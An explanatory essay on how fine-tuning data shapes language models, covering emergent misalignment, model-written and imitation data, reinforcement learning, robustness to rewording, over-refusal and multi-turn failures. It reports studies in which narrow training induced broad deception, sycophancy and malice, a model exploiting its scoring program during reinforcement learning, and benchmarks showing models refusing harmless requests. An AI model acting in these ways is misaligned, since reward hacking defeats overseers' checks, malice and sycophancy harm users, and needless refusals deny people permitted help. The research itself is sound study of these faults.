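
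In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) later trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the insecure code and the educational version. The model gave harmful answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases with the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, the reverse of the original order.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. If a model showed a behaviour in a share r of its answers before training and r′ after it, the score was

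Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it covered half the distance to the worst possible result. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's change may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Qwen may have changed so little because of its unusual design, since the training method altered only some of its parts.

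After training on insecure code, these models scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions. But the training raised discrimination by 0.18, which those questions did not detect. The original result may therefore depend strongly on the model, and a test with a few questions can fail to detect a change in character.

### Three explanations from 2026

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Nadaf distinguishes two possibilities. Training on bad answers may teach a model to imitate the kind of speaker who would give them, whatever the question. Or it may adjust parts of the model that happen to affect other answers too.

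Nadaf looked for a speaker already present in the model by giving it the same replies twice, once with the speaker introduced as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, with an overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. When Nadaf blocked this pattern of activity throughout a fine-tuning run, harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to a model without harmful fine-tuning produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

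This is good evidence that the model had a general representation of a reckless speaker before the harmful training, and that the training used it. The representation may explain more than the spread, since blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The study covers one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so the representation may not come from pretraining.

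In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that character matters more than wrong content. They had a language model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Two models trained on the evil replies showed clear malice on other subjects, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no malice, though their general knowledge declined. The sycophantic and hallucinating characters spread to other subjects even more strongly than the evil one.

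The comparison with incorrect advice is somewhat one-sided. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or clearly unethical acts. A model that had learned to give careless advice on every subject could score close to zero on that measure.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that in most of their training runs, the better a model fitted the narrow examples, the worse its answers to other questions became. They tried several schedules for the size of the training steps, hoping that one would let a model learn the examples without the wider harm, but none was clearly better.

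They also suggest that fine-tuning may weaken earlier safety training, so that the model partly returns to its pretraining prior. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the pretrained model. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation between questions.

The most relevant finding for hand-written data comes from two sets of chemistry answers from a public forum. One set contained the highest-voted answer to each question and the other the lowest-voted. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, although the low-voted answers caused more. It is hard to see why a good chemistry answer would suggest a malicious speaker, so this result fits the loss of safety training better than the persona account.

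Domingues and colleagues found almost no such harm from good answers. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with well-behaved replies, and its scores barely changed. The contrast may come from style, since forum answers don't sound like a careful assistant. LIMA also came to write like a forum member, though it had no earlier safety training to lose. But style is only one possible explanation, because the two studies used different models, tests and training settings.

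The explanations are at least partly compatible, because a reckless persona could reappear when safety training weakens. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, since each explanation rests on different models and data and nobody has tested them against one another under the same conditions.

### When a narrow set teaches too little or too much

A model trained on a narrow set of examples can generalize too little or too much. The small models in the letter-replacement experiments were trained on a few rules and could not follow new ones, while GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on flawed code, changed its answers about money and humanity. The outcome depends partly on what the model already knows. The small models had not been pretrained, so they had no general character for the examples to bring out.

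In the early experiments, both PALMS and the 14 conversations had the most effect on the largest models. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to harmful examples among models from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

It also matters whether the replies share a trait that can apply to any subject, such as politeness, even-handedness or malice, rather than a narrow one such as replacing *iss* with *art*. The educational control weakened the shared trait without changing the code much, and the wider effect largely disappeared, at least in GPT-4o.

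Varying the subjects of the examples can strengthen such a trait. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects and found more broad misalignment than when all of it came from one subject. When the subjects vary, the examples still have the attitude in common, much as varied letter-replacement rules shared only the general operation. Broader coverage therefore helps only if the replies share something the developer wants, because it would spread a writer's bad habit just as well.

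A set of examples can also teach its own facts poorly while changing what the model says about other subjects. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model was slow to learn the new facts in the examples but became more likely to make up others. A developer who tests only the subjects in the examples would notice the slow learning but could easily miss the change on other subjects.

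## Hand-written replies compared with other sources of training data

To test whether hand-writing itself causes poor answers, researchers can keep the requests the same and change only who writes the replies. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where they fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics questions with solutions written either by people or by a larger language model. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

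| Test | Before fine-tuning | Human-written solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 74.8% | 82.4% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 20.4% | 40.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 38.4% | 48.3% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 52.8% | 71.7% |

The human-written solutions made the model worse on all four tests, and the model-written ones made it better. Over three models and nine tests, the model-written solutions gave better results in 26 of 27 comparisons. Both sets had the same questions, so narrow coverage can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the human solutions, which were typically short and sometimes skipped steps. For the model-written set, they had the larger model write several solutions to each question and kept only those with the right answer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of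 incomplete solutions, and a skilled writer with the same quality checks might have done much better.

Examples from one narrow subject can still improve a model in other subjects. In another training set, every example came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a model wrote out its trial and error at length. Training on this set raised Qwen3-14B's score to 91.5% in mathematics and 43.8% in programming, but lowered it to 61.3% on following instructions. Checking a result and going back after a mistake are useful in many subjects besides Countdown. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than one point in mathematics from the same examples.

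### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Model-written examples often begin with a few written by people. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had made up, each with an instruction and one worked case. They then used the original GPT-3 to write more:

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the human-written tasks and two that it had produced earlier, and had it continue the list.
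2. GPT-3 sorted each new instruction by whether it asked for classification, such as deciding if a review is positive.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote any necessary input and then the answer. For classification it chose the answer first, because otherwise it tended to write inputs with the same answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
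4. A program discarded an instruction if its wording was too similar to an existing one (a score of 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words). It also removed tasks about images and graphs, and cases that were repetitive or contradictory.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked cases, or about 300 instructions for each original task. One of the researchers checked 200 cases and found that 92% had a valid instruction but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

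Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this set nevertheless raised its score on unfamiliar research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written replies, scored 40.8. On 252 new tasks meant to resemble what users want, the model trained on its own examples gave acceptable answers only five percentage points less often than InstructGPT. This is evidence that a developer can get a model to follow instructions without thousands of hand-written replies. But OpenAI's set also had different prompts. In addition, some of the researchers wrote the 252 test tasks and judged the answers, so the test may have favoured their own idea of a typical request.

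The original tasks are narrow in several ways that carry over to the generated instructions. Each original task is a single exchange, so the 52,000 instructions contain no conversations. University researchers invented the original tasks without drawing on users' requests, and every list that GPT-3 continued included six of them. The filter can't correct this narrowness because it compares wording rather than kinds of request.

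Many of the new instructions had little wording in common with the original 175. Wang and colleagues still expected a model trained on them to be brittle on uncommon and creative requests. GPT-3 is best at what appeared often in its pretraining text, so they thought the training would help mostly with common tasks.

Other projects reused the same 175 tasks, so any gaps in them may have carried over. Alpaca used them with replies from a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) built a set of 2.58 million examples partly from these tasks. It also compared the vocabulary of human-written and machine-written instructions by counting the different words in each 50-word stretch and averaging the counts.

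By this measure, Alpaca's instructions were as varied as human ones. They scored 77.00, or about 38 different words in every 50, while two human-written collections of research tasks scored 77.03 and 76.63. Instructions written by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored lower. The two models were given different directions and examples, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the models alone. When instructions were plotted by meaning instead of wording, one gpt-3.5-turbo set looked slightly more varied than the human collection that inspired it.

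Without further guidance, gpt-3.5-turbo also repeated itself. About 270,000 of its examples contained only 200,000 different instructions. When the researchers gave it subjects from a list of 3,500 Wikipedia categories, 276,000 of about 280,000 instructions were different and the vocabulary was more varied, but the replies were more likely to contain errors. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes a similar method, in which a model receives a topic and a type of instruction before it writes the instruction.

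### Copying a stronger model

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's replies. In 2023 several groups did this with ChatGPT and claimed that their models were almost as good. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Most of the replies came from conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

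In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The next table shows how closely the imitator matched ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| | LLaMA before fine-tuning | After training on 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
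| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Knowledge didn't improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before fine-tuning and 10 afterwards, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. When asked about two machine learning methods, one imitator produced the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but every point in its list was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that confident, well-organised answers had misled the crowd workers, who often lacked the expertise or time to notice mistakes. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

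The user-posted prompts were varied. On average, a prompt shared only 8% of its wording with the most similar other prompt, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions. But this broad coverage didn't give the model facts that it lacked. Narrow training on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions worked better, raising the score to 22. Some of the difference may be due to format, because the test calls for answers of a few words and conversational training encourages long ones.

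This explanation would also apply to replies written by people, since a knowledgeable person's answers would show a weaker model how an expert sounds without supplying most of what the expert knows. Style may also have swayed the crowd workers who compared LIMA's answers. Copying style can still be useful. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to avoid toxic text as it does, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend imitation to developers who already have a strong pretrained model and want to avoid the cost of writing examples.

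### Feedback on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning does not require hand-written replies. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred InstructGPT, which was also trained on human feedback, to a version fine-tuned only on contractors' replies. But the feedback training also added tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from customers, so some of the gain may come from broader prompt coverage rather than from reinforcement learning.

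*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning on example solutions with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Fine-tuning lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

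The researchers still had to fine-tune the model on examples before reinforcement learning, to stabilize the format of its answers. A program scored the answers, which is much easier to do for a card game than for advice about a quarrel.

The examples in this experiment were also narrow, since they all used one rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this narrowness was the real problem. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the basic training set, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the varied set, each prompt replaced them with random words and explained what they meant. Some sets also included worked reasoning. The table shows how often a Qwen model solved the puzzle.

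| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed as letters | Commands renamed as unrelated symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Examples with varied commands | 91% | 92% | 84% | 9% |
| Varied commands and worked reasoning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 55% | 10% |

The first model still solved 93% of puzzles when the researchers displayed new commands but scored its answers by the old ones. It had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. Varying that part fixed the problem, although harder puzzles also required worked reasoning. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on almost every test.

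This is strong evidence that narrow examples caused much of the failure that Chu and colleagues had attributed to fine-tuning. Developers may still need reinforcement learning, though, because Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from a model that had already been trained with it. They also tested only two tasks, and they warn that open-ended writing may be different.

Another approach keeps the examples and changes the loss. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it. A token at 90% keeps 90% of its loss, while one at 1% keeps 1%, so a surprising word in an example has less influence. On mathematics, programming and tasks with images, they report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning. Focal loss, which Klypa and Cherednichenko used to preserve variety, does roughly the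 opposite by giving more weight to improbable tokens. The best adjustment may therefore depend on whether a request has one right answer or many good ones.

Work from 2026 supports both sides. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using the same questions and the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. But the fine-tuning examples contained long reasoning by a larger model, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that process images and text, and tries to narrow it by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

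The best 2026 evidence for feedback comes from a much larger system. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 24.7% gain during reinforcement learning on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions that the company kept out of training. The figure is the developer's own and compares the model before and after this stage, so it doesn't show what further fine-tuning on the same tasks would have achieved.

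### More people, more requests

Developers can also use human writing from the web, which has far more writers than any company could hire. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model write a prompt for each of many web pages and then select the best pairs of prompts and pages. LLaMA models trained on these pairs beat all other LLaMA-based models on a public leaderboard, except those trained on a stronger model's replies. As with LIMA's forum answers, people wrote the replies, but not for the person asking.

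Users can donate their requests, which cover cases that paid writers wouldn't think of. But the people who share conversations aren't a random sample, and someone still has to supply good replies. ChatGPT wrote the replies in ShareGPT, so the fall in LLaMA's factual score after training on it doesn't show that real requests are harmful.

Two projects from 2024 recruited people more deliberately. For Aya, about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote and edited prompts and replies in 65 languages. This addressed the dominance of English in earlier datasets, but the resulting model also learned from much larger collections of translated and templated text, so its performance doesn't show how much the volunteers' work contributed. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers. Ratings like these could change what reinforcement learning rewards, but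 they don't provide new example replies.

The next table compares the main sources. The entries for cost are rough, because developers seldom publish what they spend.

| Source | Cost | Breadth | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written to order | High for each example | What the writers think of and have time for | Few examples, marked by the writers' habits |
| Web text with invented prompts | Low | Most subjects that people write about publicly | Replies meant for another reader |
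| Model-written expansion of a few tasks | Low | Many subjects, but centred on the original tasks and common text | Repetition and wrong answers |
| Imitation of a stronger model | Low, once such a model exists | As broad as the prompts | Expert style without the knowledge |
| Requests donated by users | Low, but replies cost extra | Real needs of the people who share | Over-represents some users and repeated prompts |
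| Feedback on the model's own answers | High in computing, plus the cost of scoring | Any request whose answers someone can score | Answers that exploit the scoring |

### How one developer combined them in 2026

Reflection used most of these sources to train Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It trained one copy mainly for coding and similar work and another for behaviour towards users, then combined what the two had learned. The second copy's training began with supervised fine-tuning on the following mixture.

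| Examples | Share of examples | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, science and other work shared with the first copy | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Using tools and working with a user | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Conversations of several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Following instructions over several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Recognising the limits of its knowledge | 0.91% | 0.03% |
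| Identity as an AI assistant | 0.48% | 0.01% |

For the conversations, Reflection took opening prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with chatbots, and kept at most three identical prompts from any group of similar ones. Models then played both the user and the assistant for up to 32 turns. The team removed conversations in which the assistant guessed at information it couldn't have. Hand-written material was mostly limited to small parts of the data, such as some of the examples about identity.

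The last three sets in the table make up 3% of the examples and only 0.2% of the text. They were meant to make a behaviour appear often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. For instance, the model rarely declined to answer when it lacked a fact, so about two thirds of the examples on the limits of its knowledge showed it doing so. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer then scored 1 point, declining scored 0.5 and a wrong answer scored 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5.

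Before this training, when the model could reason for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it had declined with little reasoning. After the training, which taught it when to answer but no new facts, the figure was 12%.

Reflection also gives a formula for how fast such a behaviour spreads. If π is the share of answers that show it, its log-odds L change at a rate of

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

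Here g measures how much better those answers score than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that never appears can't spread, because π is 0. With the same g, a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers starts to spread about nine times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A few well-chosen examples may therefore greatly affect the finished system, even if they cover a tiny share of requests.

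The examples' style also affected later training. When the team rewrote the reasoning in its conversation examples to be shorter and less formulaic, the model started with the same conversation score but improved much faster during reinforcement learning.

Feedback also caused problems. Some tasks required the model to ask the user for missing information, and the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team reduced this by adding penalties to the scores. In an early version of the training, the model learned to exploit the program that scored its answers, and its performance in the company's conversation tests rose and then collapsed. To catch such cases, Reflection collected new human judgements every two weeks, with five people comparing each pair of answers.

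## Tests of finished systems on requests unlike their examples

Anyone with access to a finished system can change one feature of a request, such as its wording, and see whether the answers get worse. If they do, the system is brittle, but a gap in the example replies is only one of several possible causes. Testing for each cause requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause of a failure | Comparison that would isolate it |
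|---|---|
| Gap in the example replies | Search the examples for similar requests, add some and retrain |
| Pretraining | Test the model as it was before fine-tuning |
| Training on scores or preferences | Test copies of the model saved after each stage |
| Decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token | Change the settings and nothing else |
| Limited ability | Give the same task in its plainest form |
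| Faulty marking | Mark the same answers in another way |

Outsiders can search a system's training examples or test earlier versions of it only if the developer publishes them, as OLMo's developers do. With most commercial assistants, outsiders can change only the request, the settings and how they score the replies.

### New wording and other languages

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested models fine-tuned on three public collections of tasks, and they knew which instructions the training data contained. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for the test tasks and received 319. The table compares the models' average accuracy with instructions from the training data and with the students' instructions.

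| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

These losses average 3.8 points, although the paper's text puts the average above five. They varied widely between tasks. When the smaller Alpaca model sorted texts into several categories, its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, no model lost more than 2.2 points. The students' instructions for MMLU also produced activity inside the model closer to what the training instructions produced, which suggests that models do worse on instructions that differ more from those they were trained on.

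In another comparison, the larger Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. It had apparently learned to associate certain phrases with a type of answer. This is good evidence of a coverage problem. New wording also hurt the models trained on Alpaca's machine-written instructions, so hand-writing can't be the cause. The gap between familiar and new wording stayed about the same in Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

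Later studies disagree about how much of this weakness remains. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on instructions raises average scores but leaves models almost as sensitive to wording as before. The paper cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. Such a gap tends to widen as researchers try more prompts, so it overstates what a typical user would notice.

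Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to the way answers were scored. A program that checks for one exact answer rejects a correct answer that is phrased differently, and a new prompt can easily change how a model phrases its answer. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to changes in prompt wording than researchers had believed.

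Two other tests support them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues rewrote tasks as lists of short points. Across 15 models, scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original wording. Three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reported on four models that had to choose between protecting an animal or person and protecting an object. One prompt described a spaniel in a raincoat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable change in the choices. However, the paraphrases kept every fact and the order of the options, and the paper warns that freer rewording might still have an effect.

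Large models, at least, have probably become less sensitive to plain rewording since 2023. More varied training examples may be part of the reason. *RoParQ* (2025) found that fine-tuning small models on paraphrased questions made them about as consistent as much larger ones. Larger models were also more consistent without this training, so better pretraining could also explain the improvement.

Translating a request changes every word but keeps the meaning. If the answers get worse, the cause is even harder to trace, because English dominates both pretraining text and most example sets, and a poor answer in Bengali could come from either. The type of mistake can help identify the cause. InstructGPT's tendency to reply in English to instructions in other languages looks like something more examples might correct. If a model gets a fact right in English and wrong in Bengali, the cause may be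 how pretraining linked the two languages. Dialect adds a complication because it may suggest something about the speaker, so a fair test would need to make the same request in each dialect and compare the tone of the answers as well as their accuracy.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

*XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. It also includes unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything or refusing everything. One version of Llama 2 called questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack "not meaningful" and didn't answer them, while another version answered readily. *XSTest* reports over-refusal in several leading models and attributes it to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to certain words.

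This kind of outside test can't show what caused the needless refusals. The examples are a plausible cause, because Bianchi and colleagues produced the same fault by adding too many example refusals. But training on raters' scores could have the same effect if raters mark down harmful answers more than needless refusals.

By 2026, rates of over-refusal varied widely between models and subjects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, more than most other Claude models. Across all 72, models that refused more harmless instructions were no less likely to carry out harmful ones. Safety therefore does not require over-refusal, although the more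 cautious models within some families did refuse more harmless instructions.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested responses to prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless ones 91.7% of the time, but this figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. The benchmark also presented all its prompts, including borderline ones, in four other framings.

| Model | Refusals with the original framing | Range over the other four framings |
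|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% to 87.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% to 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 4.4% to 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% to 86.7% |

Nova Pro refused almost no prompts in four of the five framings but refused most of them in the fifth. This brittleness shows that models which cope well with paraphrases can still react strongly to a different presentation. The two Claude models refused consistently, which may reflect a deliberate policy, since a company worried about biological weapons may accept many needless refusals in that field. To find out whether missing examples contributed, researchers would need to search the training data for harmless biology questions with helpful answers, and then add some.

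### Tasks spread over several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. To imitate this, Laban and colleagues took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The team ran each task ten times with each model, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

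On average, models scored 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list of short points in a single message, their scores fell by only about 5%, so neither the new wording nor a lack of ability explains most of the drop.

The models could often still do the tasks, but unreliably. For each task, the team compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). The good runs were only 16% worse than with a single message, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In the bad runs, models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts.

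Random choice of tokens was not the main cause. Even at the lowest temperature, where a model almost always picks the most likely token, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. The team also tried ending each conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the original single message. Since the final message contained all the necessary information, the earlier part of the conversation must have lowered the score.

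Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on these models and found a loss of 33%, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score lost when the task came in pieces |
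|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

These are absolute losses, so they aren't comparable with the 39% and 33%. In this test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 29% less than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies hurt its final answer. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. Replacing the replies with equally long filler worked just as well in a smaller comparison, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

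That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to issue commands to other software and made results worse in programming, presumably because earlier replies contained useful code. This is direct evidence that early mistakes can cause later ones, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation, but a model's earlier replies can also help it. The experiment kept the user's messages fixed, whereas a real user might have noticed the mistake and objected.

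The loss also appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that it persists when a system can look up documents. There, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model on complete questions, but the two were level in conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first questions and 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This test is more realistic than Laban's but less controlled, because follow-up questions may simply be harder.

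It is uncertain how much of the problem comes from example replies. LIMA improved greatly after its developers added 30 dialogues, which shows that a lack of conversations in the training data can cause failures of this general kind. Today's assistants have trained on many conversations, but perhaps on few in which the user leaves out something essential and the assistant waits or asks for it. Training on preferences may also contribute, because people who judge one answer at a time may favour a complete answer over a question. Reflection found that rewarding Beam for requesting missing information made it ask too often, which suggests that training can change this behaviour. A direct test would be to add conversations in which the user gives information late to an open model's examples, retrain it, and repeat Laban's experiment.

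### The same answer to open questions

Sameness is easiest to see when a request has many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended English queries from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means practically the same.

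In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." With a decoding method intended to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

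In a reanalysis titled *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers lack a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated queries, which is about 0.11. Two answers to the same query share a subject and a format, so they will score higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

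Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river, down from 90.2% in the answers from 43 of the original models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Across all 12, the newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original finding, so this kind of sameness has probably not decreased much.

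People have also called time a river for thousands of years, and neither study measured how often they would say it if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey but suspected that most submissions came from language models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that included people. On standard tests of creativity, models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers accounted for differences in structure.

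Rewording the prompt can make the answers less concentrated on one idea. The most effective rewordings, which cast the model as a poet or told it to avoid the obvious choice, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The number of distinct ideas didn't reliably rise.

### Where the river comes from

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) used LIMA, a set of examples that anyone can search. LIMA contains no requests for metaphors, so the team could control exactly what a model learned about them. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 LIMA examples and 30 added metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For four of the topics, it clearly used one image more often than any other, although none of the examples contained that image.

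Next they added one metaphor for each topic and retrained the model. When the metaphor used what was already the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. A food metaphor such as "Time is a sandwich" had no effect, and 48% of the answers about time still used a river.

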